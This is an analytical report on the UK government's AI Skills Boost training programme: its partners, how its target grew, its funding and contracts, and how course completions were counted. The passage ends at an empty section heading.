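# The UK's AI Skills Boost Programme: Its Growth from June 2025 to January 2026

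## From the June 2025 launch to the January 2026 expansion

Through the AI Skills Boost programme, the UK government and a group of companies and public bodies offer adults free short courses in using artificial intelligence at work. Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, launched the partnership behind it in June 2025 with eleven companies and a target of training 7.5 million UK workers. In January 2026 the government raised the target to 10 million by 2030, added thirteen partners and opened the training to every adult in the country. The foundation courses are online and non-technical. They teach people to use AI tools for everyday tasks such as drafting text or completing routine administration, and the shortest take under 20 minutes.

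In *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer published with the expansion, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave the programme three purposes: to help workers adapt to workplaces where AI tools are common, to direct support to the groups of workers who most need it, and to raise productivity by spreading the use of AI through the economy.

DSIT led the programme until the summer of 2026, but other organisations did most of the work. The companies write the courses. Skills England, the government body that identifies skill needs in England, wrote the standard that the free foundation courses must meet. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, worked with the accountancy and consulting firm PwC to build the AI Skills Hub, the website where people find the courses.

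The Hub began in 2025 as a separate and narrower project. According to PwC UK's *Innovate UK Launches AI Skills Hub to turbocharge growth in critical industries*, it would focus at first on four groups of industries: agriculture and food processing; construction; the creative industries; and transport, logistics and warehousing. Employers in those industries had told PwC that cost and the difficulty of finding suitable training held them back more than staff reluctance did, which supports offering a free directory of courses. In November 2025, a minister in the House of Lords still described the Hub and the partnership with the eleven companies as two parallel efforts, in an exchange published by Westminster Brief, but the January 2026 expansion joined them.

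### Starmer's announcement in June 2025

Starmer announced the partnership at London Tech Week on 9 June 2025. Most of the government's press release, *PM launches national skills drive to unlock opportunities for young people*, was about TechFirst, a £187 million scheme mainly for pupils, students and researchers. A separate plan, described near the end, gave government and industry until 2030 to teach 7.5 million workers the skills they most need for using AI.

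Eleven companies had signed up: Accenture, Amazon, Barclays, BT, Google, IBM, Intuit, Microsoft, Sage, Salesforce and SAS. They promised to make high-quality training materials free and widely available to workers in businesses of every size over the following five years. The training would focus on using AI systems such as chatbots and large language models (the text-generating systems that chatbots run on) to raise productivity across a wide range of jobs. The government also promised courses for particular sectors, including healthcare, finance and manufacturing.

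The target counts people trained, but the companies committed to supplying materials. The announcement set no minimum course length and no test of what workers should be able to do afterwards, and it did not divide the 7.5 million among the eleven firms. Several of the firms, including Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, sell the kind of tools that the training teaches people to use, so they had commercial as well as public-spirited reasons to take part.

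The chip designer NVIDIA was not one of the eleven partners, although the summary at the top of the press release listed it with Google and Microsoft among the firms backing the government's "skills drive", in the same sentence as the 7.5 million target, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared with Starmer that day. NVIDIA instead signed two memorandums of understanding with the government, one on developing a national AI talent pipeline and one on university research into AI in advanced connectivity technologies. It also agreed to expand its AI lab in Bristol. Huang spoke of training AI developers, whereas the partnership was meant for people who use AI in other jobs.

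Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, held the partnership's first meeting on Friday 13 June. DSIT's own list of partners, published afterwards, omits NVIDIA. *Tech giants join government to kick off plans* reports that the group discussed future skill needs and ways to make training more accessible, and "worked towards agreeing" terms of reference and a schedule of regular meetings to track progress. The partnership therefore had a headline target before it had agreed its terms of reference.

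The companies' pledges varied. DSIT gave a number of people only for Microsoft, which had already committed to training 1 million workers in AI by the end of 2025. Sage and SAS would provide training resources, and SAS said in its own announcement that businesses would also get access to its AI experts. IBM would draw on SkillsBuild, its existing training platform, and Amazon pointed to programmes it already ran free for learners, such as AWS Educate and AWS Skill Builder. Much of what the companies brought in June 2025 was therefore existing training that the partnership could promote to more people. This affects any later measure of growth, because a company could add to the programme's total by doing only what it had already planned.

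techUK, the trade association for the technology industry, was not yet a partner, but it responded on the day of the launch. In techUK's *Turning our AI skills ambition into action* (2025), its chief executive, Julian David, welcomed the target and asked for "clearer delivery" on the government's earlier AI plans, in particular more collaboration within industry to help companies of all sizes retrain their staff.

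### When the name appeared

Neither of the June 2025 press releases uses the name "AI Skills Boost". Starmer's government called the programme a "government-industry partnership", and BT's chief executive called it the government's "AI upskilling partnership". The minister in the Lords did not use the name in November 2025 either. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that on 14 January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, answered a written question about AI training by citing the partnership with 11 companies, the 7.5 million target and the AI Skills Hub. He also did not use the name.

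The name "AI Skills Boost" came into use two weeks later, on 28 January 2026. In *AI Skills Boost*, published that day, Phil Smith (2026), the chair of Skills England, wrote that DSIT had "today unveiled" the programme, which he described as a package of free short courses developed by industry. In an explainer of the same date, DSIT applied the name to the whole initiative since June 2025, and Computer Weekly followed that usage when it listed the "founding partners of the AI Skills Boost programme".

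Smith uses the name AI Skills Boost for a set of foundation courses that became available in January 2026. DSIT uses it more broadly, to include all the AI training that the eleven companies had delivered in the previous seven months, and it used this broader meaning when it reported just over a million completed courses. That total therefore does not refer only to the short courses that award a badge.

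### Kendall's expansion in January 2026

Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as Technology Secretary, announced the expansion on 28 January 2026 at Bloomberg's offices in London. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (2026), her first on AI in the post, she argued that AI was now "the engine of economic power and of hard power" and that the government's task was to help people through the changes AI would bring. DSIT's press release, *Free AI training for all*, set the new target of 10 million workers by 2030, including at least 2 million employees of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), firms with fewer than 250 employees. It also linked the programme to a claim that wider use of AI could add up to £140 billion a year to the economy.

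In June 2025 the companies had promised materials to workers in businesses. After the January 2026 expansion, any adult in the UK could use the AI Skills Hub to take a course that met Skills England's standard and receive a virtual badge on finishing it. PwC became the programme's official delivery partner. PwC UK (2026) reported that its groundwork on the Hub since 2025 had included more than 65 events in cities such as Cardiff, Belfast, Bradford and Glasgow, and interviews, surveys and other consultations with over 2,000 employers and learners.

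| | 9 June 2025 | 28 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who announced it | Keir Starmer, Prime Minister | Liz Kendall, Technology Secretary |
| Name | None beyond "government-industry partnership" | AI Skills Boost |
| Target for 2030 | 7.5 million workers | 10 million workers, at least 2 million of them in SMEs |
| Official share of the workforce | "around 20%" | "nearly a third" |
| Who can take the training | Workers in businesses of any size | Every adult in the UK |
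| The offer | Free training materials for five years | Free courses on the AI Skills Hub, with a badge for those that meet the standard |
| Partners | 11 companies | 24 organisations, plus PwC as delivery partner |

DSIT said in the cover note to its *AI Skills Boost explainer* (2026) that the 10 million target was an increase on the original 7.5 million, but some of those involved still used the old figure. In the statements DSIT printed beneath its press release, Matt Prebble, the head of Accenture in the UK and Ireland, spoke of "re-skilling 7.5 million people over the next 3 years", which also changed the deadline. Zahra Bahrololoumi, the chief executive of Salesforce UK and Ireland, supported an "AI Skills Taskforce in its mission to train 7.5 million workers". PwC UK twice gave the target as 7.5 million in its announcement, on the day it became responsible for delivery.

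The most likely explanation is that these organisations wrote their statements before they knew of the new target, since Narayan had still given Parliament the old figure on 14 January. If so, the higher target was set late in the preparations and was not based on the training plans of the partners who would have to meet it. This fits DSIT's account, which attributed the increase to large new partners joining, especially the NHS, but DSIT published no estimate of how many of the extra 2.5 million workers each would reach.

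### What the new partners can add

Most of the eleven founding organisations took part because they had courses to offer, but nine of the thirteen newcomers are public bodies or membership organisations whose main contribution is access to people.

The NHS is the most prominent partner. DSIT called it Britain's biggest employer and said that NHS workers and local government employees would be among those to benefit. The press release includes statements from most of the partners but none from the NHS, and it gives no number of NHS staff to train, no date, and no commitment to let nurses or porters study during working hours. Computer Weekly reported that the government was promoting the courses to NHS and council staff, which is more modest than an employer-run training programme. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, was a little more specific. Its chair, Louise Gittins,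 said councils could encourage people to take the foundation courses locally and train residents, businesses and their own workers.

techUK is one of five business bodies that joined. The others are the British Chambers of Commerce, the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), the Federation of Small Businesses and the Institute of Directors. Announcing its membership, techUK (2026) undertook to help equip 10 million people with AI skills. Its members would contribute the expertise to build the courses and their experience of delivering training. It set no number for itself. All eleven founding companies were already techUK members, so what it can add is the rest of its membership.

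techUK also had a view of its own about where the training should go. It had long urged the government to update the Skills Toolkit, a collection of free online courses from 2020, and it argued that the emphasis must now move from basic digital skills to advanced qualifications that people can build up in stages. The foundation courses, which assume no experience, are at best a first step towards that.

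The other business bodies mostly offered to publicise the programme. The CBI said it would direct members to resources and give business leaders chances to learn from one another. Tina McKenzie of the Federation of Small Businesses said 46% of small businesses felt they lacked the skills or knowledge to use AI well. Such bodies are probably the government's best route to the 2 million SME employees, since small firms seldom have a training department.

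The Department for Education, which oversees schools and colleges, joined, as did the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the jobcentres. Neither department contributed a statement. Jobcentres could bring in people looking for work, but it is uncertain whether these learners should be counted as "workers".

The remaining four are firms. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, has run a training academy in the UK since 1998 and said it had taught nearly 600,000 people there. Multiverse sells workplace training, and Cognizant is an IT services company with its own skills initiative. Pax8 supplies software through a network of IT providers that serve smaller businesses, and presented that network as its contribution.

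Kendall also used the speech to launch the AI and the Future of Work Unit, a cross-government team that will study how AI affects the economy and the labour market and advise on when new policies are needed. A panel from business, universities, civil society and trade unions supports the unit. Its members include Mike Clancy, general secretary of the Prospect union, and the economists Daniel Susskind and Diane Coyle.

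### The targets as shares of the workforce

The government described 7.5 million workers as around 20% of the workforce and 10 million as nearly a third. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the first implies a workforce of about 37.5 million and the second implies slightly more than 30 million. The UK workforce did not shrink enough between June and January to explain the difference.

DSIT's explainer contains the figures for a check. It puts the UK's gross value added in 2024 (GVA, the value of what the economy produces after subtracting bought-in inputs) at about £2,568 billion, and average GVA per worker at about £77,000. Dividing the total by the average gives the number of workers:

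£2,568 billion ÷ £77,000 ≈ 33.4 million

On that base, 7.5 million is 22.5% of the workforce and 10 million is 30%. Both official descriptions are defensible as loose rounding, but in opposite directions. The 20% might have come from using a count of jobs, which would be larger than a count of people because some people hold more than one job, but the June press releases don't show the calculation.

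The target rose by a third, from 7.5 million to 10 million. The rounded workforce shares make the increase look larger, because going from "around 20%" to "nearly a third" suggests growth of half or more. Some partners then dropped the "nearly", and techUK called 10 million "a third of the UK workforce".

The courses are open to all adults, including students, retired people and those out of work, but the target and both percentages refer to workers. Unless the Hub and the companies record whether a learner has a job, the government could reach 10 million learners without training 30% of the workforce.

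### The comparison with the Open University

DSIT called the expanded scheme the "biggest targeted training programme since Harold Wilson started the Open University", the distance-learning institution that Wilson's government set up in 1969. In the Lords exchange of November 2025, Lord Evans had already suggested repeating the university's success with AI courses for the whole population, perhaps under the name "Open AI for all". He argued that the university had reached people who could not or would not attend residential courses, and that BBC broadcasts had made it part of national life.

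DSIT bases its comparison on size, explaining in a note to the press release that about 2 million people have Open University degrees and that AI Skills Boost aims to reach 10 million workers. It is therefore comparing degrees earned over more than half a century with a target for 2030.

The two also measure very different amounts of learning. A UK honours degree is normally 360 credits, at a notional ten hours of study per credit, or 3,600 hours in all. Some of the AI courses take under 20 minutes. Even if all 10 million learners studied for ten hours each, the total would be 100 million hours, the study time of about 28,000 degrees. Measured by hours of study, AI Skills Boost would be a small fraction of the Open University's size even if it met its target.

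The note does not support the word "since" either. DSIT compared the programme only with the Open University, but showing that it is the biggest since 1969 would require comparing it with the other national training schemes of the intervening decades, such as those for apprentices or unemployed people. DSIT could reasonably claim that, if the programme meets its target, it will have given some AI training to about five times as many people as hold Open University degrees. Kendall nevertheless repeated the comparison in June 2026, by which time the wording had changed from "targeted training programme" to "the biggest national training effort" since Wilson's Open University.

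### New partners and a new government

That speech, *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026), began the programme's next round of growth. On 8 June 2026, during London Tech Week, Kendall restated the target of 10 million people, including 2 million in small and medium-sized businesses, and announced eight new industry partners in priority sectors such as manufacturing and the creative industries.

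One of them was Enterprise Nation, a membership network for small businesses. It named four of the others: Adobe, Pearson, the manufacturers' organisation Make UK, and ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales (Enterprise Nation, 2026). On the day of Kendall's speech, the Chartered Management Institute announced that DSIT had selected it as a strategic partner (CMI, 2026). Together, these organisations probably account for six of the eight.

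Their contributions are more specific than those of January. Adobe (2026) agreed to put free courses from its Digital Academy on the AI Skills Hub. Pearson (2026), the education and testing company, offered its experience in assessment and digital credentials to help the initiative move from "training participation to verified workforce readiness". This wording tactfully describes a real weakness, since a person can take part in a course without getting better at the job. Enterprise Nation gained a place in working groups on SME training, incentives, badges and evaluation, where it can pass on feedback from its community of 180,000 small business owners.

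ICAEW (2026) said the programme would focus in 2026 on foundation training and on skills in SMEs and the public sector. Enterprise Nation's survey of 1,320 small businesses suggests a reason for involving an accountancy body. Only 22% of owners would turn to the government for advice on technology, and most go to their accountant first.

Existing partners added to their commitments too. According to *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, the government's press release for the summit, IBM was adding free AI courses to SkillsBuild in support of the 10 million target, and Cisco had signed a memorandum of understanding with DSIT to explore further help for AI Skills Boost. The target had risen from 7.5 million to 10 million in January, not at the summit as Enterprise Nation wrote.

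Six weeks later, Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as Prime Minister in July 2026, abolished DSIT, the programme's department. Kendall left the government, as did Kyle, who had become Business Secretary. Jones (2026) reported in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT* that Jonathan Reynolds had returned as Business Secretary with science added to the job. DSIT's responsibilities went to the Cabinet Office, an enlarged business department, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Machinery of government changes*, 2026).

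The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, does not mention AI Skills Boost or the training of workers in AI. It assigns AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, and science and innovation to the business department, renamed the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). In August Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee that had overseen DSIT, was still pressing ministers about where its teams would go. She said that the distribution reported in the media "remains unconfirmed", according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026).

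On 3 November the Cabinet Office and DBIST awarded more than £800,000 to four AI training projects in Barnsley, where the government is testing ways of bringing AI into local services and workplaces (Cabinet Office, *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders*, 2026). The money came from the AI Upskilling Challenge Fund. Earlier in the year, in *Faster care for patients, less admin for NHS staff*, the government had said the fund would build on its work to equip 10 million workers with AI skills. The fund pays for more personal help than an online course can give. One project will take mobile training units to hospital and care staff, and another will help 140 people at six manufacturing, engineering and construction firms use AI for quotes, tenders and safety paperwork.

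On 1 December, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced a package of discounts and training for small firms from 17 technology and finance companies. These include Barclays, BT, Google, Intuit and Microsoft, all founding partners of AI Skills Boost. The department's *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026) describes the package as building on programmes such as "the government-industry initiative AI Skills Boost".

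AI Skills Boost has therefore survived the department that created it. DBIST seems most likely to be responsible for it now, because it speaks for the programme in public and deals with many of the same companies. However, the Cabinet Office controls AI strategy and shares responsibility for AI training, and the government has not made clear how the work is divided. The 10 million target also still stands, but mainly because nobody has withdrawn it. Kendall and Narayan both restated it in June 2026, Narayan in a written answer, and no replacement had appeared by early December. When DBIST named the programme on 1 December, it described the aim as equipping the workforce to use AI "confidently and effectively", without giving a number.

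## What the £187 million pays for

The £187 million that Starmer announced in June 2025 is the budget of TechFirst, and more than three-quarters of it goes to university students and researchers. None of it pays for training the 7.5 million workers. Companies supply those workers' courses, and the government's main spending on the training is a contract worth about £4 million for the AI Skills Hub.

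News reports often combined the two. Learning News reported that the £187 million scheme would bring AI and digital skills to 1 million pupils and 7.5 million adults, and ITPro's *‘A major step forward’* described TechFirst as training for workers as well as young people. In July 2026 an analyst at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, made a similar link by calling the Hub a "flagship component" of TechFirst in *UK AI Skills Hub* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. The government's own wording made the mistake easy, because it put the £187 million and the 7.5 million workers next to each other in the opening summary of its press release and promised that TechFirst would train "people of all ages and backgrounds".

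### TechFirst's four strands

The budgets that the government gave for the four strands in *PM launches national skills drive to unlock opportunities for young people* use up the whole sum:

£24 million + £96.8 million + £48.4 million + £18 million = £187.2 million

| Strand | Budget in June 2025 | What it was to buy |
|---|---|---|
| TechYouth | £24 million | Technology and AI activities for 1 million secondary school students over three years |
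| TechGrad | £96.8 million | Scholarships for 1,000 undergraduates a year, plus 100 research master's places and 100 AI scholarships |
| TechExpert | £48.4 million | Up to £10,000 in extra funding for each of 500 doctoral students |
| TechLocal | £18 million | Seed funding for regional innovators and small businesses to develop products and adopt AI |

The amounts per person vary widely. TechYouth works out at £24 a student. Undergraduates on a TechGrad scholarship receive £4,000 a year and summer placements, while the Spärck AI Scholarship covers full tuition and living costs for master's students at nine universities. The University of Oxford's *Government's national skills drive increases tech-focused doctoral stipends* reports a stipend of £31,000 for doctoral students in selected training centres. DSIT later described the TechExpert money as up to £10,000 a year. At that rate, 500 students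 would receive £20 million over four years, so the strand's £48.4 million must also cover other costs, such as further intakes or the "wraparound support" that DSIT promised.

Later statements confirm that this budget does not cover the workers' training. When an MP asked how much DSIT would spend on improving IT skills over the following 12 months, Narayan (2026), in *ICT*, cited only TechFirst, with up to £42 million in the 2026/27 financial year and £187 million over four years. That money is for pupils, students and a grant fund to help skilled people into work. DSIT's *TechFirst* (2025), a guidance page updated in May 2026, lists AI Skills Boost among the schemes the government runs "in addition to the TechFirst programme".

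### How TechLocal grew to £27 million

In January 2026 DSIT announced £27 million for TechLocal over four years, up from £18 million in June 2025. In *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands*, DSIT described the £27 million as part of the same £187 million. If that total did not change, the extra £9 million came from elsewhere in TechFirst.

DSIT did not say where TechLocal's extra money came from. Some may have come from TechGrad, which by May 2026 offered up to 900 undergraduate scholarships a year rather than 1,000. At £4,000 a year for a three-year degree, 100 fewer scholarships in each of four intakes would save £4.8 million, about half of what TechLocal gained. DSIT may also have moved an activity from one strand to another. TechLocal now includes £7.8 million for new AI degrees and graduate traineeships, which would have fitted TechGrad as well and would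 account for most of the increase. Both explanations are guesses, but the June 2025 strand budgets are clearly out of date.

TechLocal's purpose also changed. In June 2025 it was a fund for new products and AI adoption, with a panel of local technology businesses in each region choosing the winners. By January 2026 it had become two grant competitions for jobs and training. One offers up to £7.6 million to projects that help people into entry-level technology jobs of at least 25 hours a week, lasting at least six months. The other is the £7.8 million for degrees and traineeships, which the OECD's analyst listed as if it were additional to the £27 million. Innovate UK's *TechLocal*, which sets the rules for the jobs competition, keeps part of the original purpose by requiring applicants to show how skilled recruits will help small firms adopt new technologies.

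Together the two competitions account for £15.4 million of the £27 million. The other £11.6 million was probably for later rounds of the jobs competition, since Innovate UK called the 2026 round the first of a possible four. Three more rounds of the same size would cost £22.8 million, so later rounds would have to be fewer or smaller. In July 2026 the government's page listed further rounds in 2027 and 2028, but the government has since removed them, according to *TechFirst Local* (2026) by GovDiff, which tracks changes to official web pages. It is uncertain whether they will go ahead.

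TechLocal is the strand that comes closest to helping adult workers, but on a small scale and at a much higher cost. If the £7.6 million produces the 1,000 jobs the government wants, each will have cost £7,600. TechFirst has also gained schemes that were not in the June 2025 breakdown, including a programme to help at least 300 women into technology jobs and, according to *TechFirst*, a pilot that prepares young people at risk of unemployment for digital apprenticeships.

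### The contract for the AI Skills Hub

The largest public payment clearly linked to the workers' training went to PwC from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes Innovate UK. UKRI (2024) advertised the contract on 16 July 2024, almost a year before Starmer's announcement, with an estimated value of £4,166,666.67 excluding VAT. Including VAT at 20%, that comes to £5 million, which was presumably the budget.

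UKRI received 11 tenders and signed a contract with PwC on 16 December 2024. The price in the award notice was £4,148,645 excluding VAT (UKRI, 2025), only about £18,000 below the advertised estimate. UKRI gave quality 85% of the marks and price 15%, so bidders had little reason to bid much lower.

These two notices show why reported figures for the cost differ. Ministers round it to £4 million, as Baroness Lloyd of Effra did in an April 2026 answer published by Parallel Parliament. Critics and newspapers usually round the contract price to £4.1 million. The £4.2 million figure matches the earlier estimate. With VAT, the price is just under £5 million.

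UKRI could also extend the contract by a year for £822,522. The award notice lists this sum as "included", which might mean it is part of the £4.1 million, but the original tender listed the extension's price separately, so the total is more likely about £4.97 million before VAT. The contract was due to end on 31 March 2026 and the Hub was still running that August, so UKRI probably extended it.

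The contract itself, which UKRI (2025) released with PwC's detailed charges and most of its bid blacked out, covered much more than a website. PwC had to:

- build an online platform with an "impartial" catalogue of AI training;
- run outreach such as workshops and roadshows, reaching 500 organisations in the first six months and 2,000 in the year after that;
- report regularly on gaps in skills and training;
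- survey users when they registered, and again after 6 to 12 months, to find out whether they were using what they had learned.

UKRI ordered a catalogue of existing courses, together with research and events, and expressly excluded the writing of courses. This weakens a common complaint about the price. Content Design London, a firm that specialises in web content, objected in *The public deserves services that are useful, usable and safe* that the public had received "a list of 14 links to courses that already existed". The £4.1 million was not all for the links, but the charges are blacked out, so it is impossible to tell how much went on the site. PwC did not have to create all the software, because the Hub runs on another company's platform, Invision Community, as Lloyd explained in an answer that Parallel Parliament published.

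UKRI also designed the contract for a different purpose, as part of BridgeAI, an Innovate UK programme to spread AI in industries that had been slow to adopt it. The specification mostly cited evidence of a shortage of specialists. Employers lacked people with skills in machine learning, programming and advanced statistics, and had an estimated 178,000 to 234,000 data jobs to fill, while universities produced about 10,000 data scientists a year. The original contract had two months left when Kendall made the Hub the main entry point for 10 million adults, most of whom need only basic skills.

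The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sought a replacement in August 2026. Its *Invitation to Tender* (2026) offered up to £1.5 million excluding VAT for a single site combining AI Skills Boost and the AI Skills Hub, from October 2026 to March 2029. That is about £600,000 a year, compared with roughly £3.2 million a year under the original PwC contract. The new supplier has to check course quality and manage digital credentials, but the summary of the work does not include the events and research PwC had to provide. UKRI had wanted the Hub to become self-sustaining and had asked PwC for a plan to fund it until 2034. The new tender suggests the Hub still depends on public money.

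### The cost per worker

Dividing the ministers' figure by the target gives a very low cost:

£4 million ÷ 10 million workers = 40p per worker

Adding the optional extension and the full budget of the replacement contract raises this to about 65p. Both figures assume that the programme reaches all 10 million people. The same £4 million comes to about £71 for each of the 55,952 people who had registered on the Hub by 19 March 2026. That overstates the programme's overall cost per person, because the companies also train people elsewhere.

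The 40p figure excludes most of the training's cost. The companies pay to write, host and update their courses. Skills England and DSIT staff spend time on the programme, and so do the business groups and councils that promote it.

The learners' time is probably the largest cost. DSIT put the average worker's output at about £77,000 a year, or roughly £48 an hour for someone who works 1,600 hours. A 20-minute course taken during working hours uses about £16 of an employee's time. For 10 million workers that would be £160 million, or 40 times the ministers' figure for the Hub contract, and many courses last longer. Employers bear this cost if they let staff study at work; otherwise learners use their free time.

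The government also pays for other AI training. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, Narayan listed conversion courses in AI and data science, a pilot fund for training in businesses, digital apprenticeships and Skills Bootcamps. Western (2025), in *Apprentices*, also pointed to the Adult Skills Fund. Public bodies buy training for their own staff too. UKRI, the public body behind the Hub, decided on 27 January 2026 to spend £278,000 excluding VAT on two years of training in the use of AI assistants. This was the day before Kendall opened the free courses to every adult. UKRI (2026) asked for lessons tailored to specific job roles, monthly updates and measures of whether staff were using the tools.

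Lloyd told the Lords that the government would judge the Hub's value for money by how much people use it, by surveys of learners' skills and employability, and by gains such as time saved and wider use of AI in organisations. These are sensible measures, and the surveys UKRI required from PwC should supply some of the data.

### Relying on the companies' courses

Narayan said industry delivered the AI Skills Boost courses "at no cost to government". There is a good case for this arrangement. The companies already had much of the material, and each extra learner adds very little to the cost of running an online course. They also know their own products and can revise the lessons when the products change. Buying training for 10 million workers at even £100 each would cost the government £1 billion, more than five times the TechFirst budget. Free courses also remove the cost to employers, which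 29% of them named as one of the biggest barriers to data skills training in research that UKRI cited.

The main objection is that the companies recover their costs by winning customers. Someone who learns to draft a report with one firm's assistant is more likely to ask for that assistant at work. PwC UK was open about this commercial purpose when the Hub opened in June 2025, promising that it would "open new markets for training providers and create sales channels for AI technology partners". UKRI had asked for an impartial catalogue, but it had also asked PwC to give businesses access to "readily available" AI tools. In January 2026 the head of Salesforce in the UK argued that a lack of talent, as well as technology, was holding back the adoption of AI. Free training is a way for companies that sell AI software to remove that obstacle to sales.

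Training providers can also gain customers. The evinfo.info article *The new UK AI Skills Hub essentially provides links to advertisements* reported that the Hub had recommended a film-making class for £750 and an advertising course for £590. One user's experience is weak evidence about the whole catalogue, but it shows that the Hub could lead people from a free national programme to paid courses.

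A course can be good even if its provider has a commercial motive, and a small business that already pays for Microsoft's or Google's software may want exactly the training those companies offer. The objection matters more for public services. If NHS and council staff learn on one supplier's tools and their employers then buy licences for them, taxpayers will later pay part of the cost of the "free" training. Courses that teach skills people can use with any company's product would reduce that risk.

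## How many courses and learners have been counted

In January 2026 the eleven founding partners of AI Skills Boost reported to DSIT that their AI courses had been completed 1,001,147 times since June 2025. Ministers usually round this to "over 1 million courses". A person who finishes three courses adds three to the total, whereas the programme's target is 10 million workers. DSIT did not estimate how many people had completed the courses.

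### What the million includes

The companies supplied the data and DSIT published the total. DSIT's explainer mentions no independent check and no shared definition of a course, so firms could have counted courses very differently. Google, for instance, offers 10-minute lessons alongside longer courses and preparation for professional certificates. It is unclear whether a 10-minute lesson would count as a course.

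The total covers every level, from introductory AI literacy to data science and machine learning engineering. DSIT did not say whether the companies counted only learners in the UK. They almost certainly did, because worldwide totals would be far higher. Google alone reported more than 26 million completed courses, labs and credentials in a year, across all subjects.

The count consists of customers, clients and users of the companies' training platforms, and the companies' own employees. Barclays said in January that it had given 100,000 staff around the world access to AI, and any UK employee who finished an AI course as part of such a rollout could appear in the national total. The target does not exclude these employees, but a bank or software firm introducing AI has its own reasons to train its staff.

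DSIT refused to give figures for individual partners or courses, citing "commercial sensitivity", which FE Week's *AI skills hub risks copy and paste of past failure* also reported. This is partly reasonable, because a breakdown by company would show each firm how many people its rivals were training. However, DSIT could have made the combined total much more useful by splitting it into beginners' and advanced courses, or into partners' employees and everyone else, without revealing any single firm's numbers.

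The total passed one million by only 1,147. If DSIT had left out any sizeable group, such as the partners' employees or the civil servants whose training it also included, the total would have fallen below the headline figure.

### One Big Thing

Those civil servants took part in One Big Thing, a yearly campaign in which the UK civil service asks all its staff to learn about the same subject. The subject was data in 2023, innovation in 2024 and AI in 2025. The AI round, called "AI for All", ran from 13 October 2025 to 13 February 2026, according to the Civil Service's *The theme for One Big Thing 2025 is AI for All* (2025). Staff took either a new 60-minute online course or a version designed by their own department, and then joined local activities on using AI in their work. The online course had four 15-minute modules, according to the Civil Service's *One Big Thing 'AI for All' is live*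 (2025).

DSIT's explainer confirms that the million includes One Big Thing courses but doesn't state how many. Baroness Lloyd gave the nearest available figure in March 2026, in an answer published by Parallel Parliament. She said that over 221,000 civil servants, or roughly two in five, had taken part in One Big Thing.

Taking part is not the same as finishing. In the 2023 round, 212,000 officials took part but they completed 182,000 core courses, as Dunton (2024), in *Cabinet Office hails One Big Thing data-skills success*, reported. That is about 86 completions for every 100 participants. The UK government's *Evaluating One Big Thing 2023* found a similar rate, with 82% of those who registered completing the initial online modules. Applying both rates to 2025 gives a range:

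221,000 × 82% ≈ 181,000

221,000 × 86% ≈ 190,000

If each of these people was counted once, One Big Thing accounted for up to 19% of the million. The true share was probably lower, because the companies reported in January and the campaign continued until mid-February. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, seems to have started slowly. National Technology News' *HMRC puts over 25,000 staff through AI training* reported that 13.2% of HMRC staff had completed part one. That is about 9,500 people, based on a workforce of 72,258 in December 2025.

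The way the civil service recorded its modules could push the share in the other direction. HMRC issued one badge for a 15-minute introduction (HMRC, *Part 1*) and another for the beginners' pathway that followed (HMRC, *Part 2*, 2025), so an official who finished both could appear in the records twice. If DSIT had counted all four modules of the standard course separately, 181,000 people would have produced over 720,000 completions. That seems unlikely, because it would leave fewer than 300,000 for the customers and employees of eleven large companies.

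It is also unclear which One Big Thing courses DSIT meant. DSIT said that the industry partners had delivered the million courses and supplied the data, but the Cabinet Office developed the introductory module. DSIT may therefore have included only the company-made courses that departments used during the campaign, in which case One Big Thing's contribution could be small. A reasonable guess is that One Big Thing supplied between a tenth and a fifth of the total, but DSIT has published too little to rule out a higher or lower share.

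### Training that would have happened anyway

One Big Thing is the clearest example of training that did not depend on the partnership. The Cabinet Office announced the campaign's AI theme on 9 June 2025 (Markson, 2025, *All civil servants to get AI training*), the same day Starmer announced the 7.5 million target and four days before the companies first met. The campaign was already in its third year. The UK government found that 161,152 civil servants had completed the 60-minute online course in the 2024 round, which was on innovation. Without AI Skills Boost, the civil service would still have run the campaign in 2025, almost certainly on AI.

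HMRC's use of Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, is a similar case. Horton (2025), in *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout*, described a plan for 32,000 licences in 2025, rising to 50,000 in 2026. Staff had to complete a 90-minute training course before their licence would work. By December, 25,549 staff had received Copilot training, well over twice as many as had finished part one of One Big Thing. Microsoft's count covers its customers' staff, but it is uncertain whether it includes these. If it does, those completions resulted from HMRC's decision to buy the software.

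Some of the companies had already set their own training targets. In September 2023, IBM promised to train 2 million people in AI over three years (Fore and Suarez, 2023, *To address AI's growing skills gap*). Those three years covered the whole period of DSIT's first count, so a British learner on IBM's platform could count towards both IBM's target and the government's.

Demand for AI courses was rising quickly in other countries too. The online course provider Coursera recorded 5.4 million enrolments in generative AI courses in 2025, nearly double the previous year's total, according to its *2026's fastest growing skills and top learning trends from 2025* (2025). In 2026 the rate rose again, from one enrolment every four seconds to one every three, according to Axios' *Coursera, Udemy complete merger to build AI-era skills giant* (2026). These are worldwide enrolments, and many people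 who enrol never finish, but the figures make it likely that British completions would have grown even without a national programme.

The most useful comparison would be with the same companies' UK completions in the seven months before June 2025, but DSIT gave no such figure. If the companies had already delivered 700,000 in that time, for example, the programme could have added at most 300,000 of the million, and rising demand would explain some of those. On the available evidence, most of the first million completions would probably have happened anyway, especially as the national campaign for the free courses began only after the companies had reached the million. The partnership may still have encouraged the companies to advertise their courses more widely or run extra workshops, but no published figures show how much difference this made.

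### The companies' own totals

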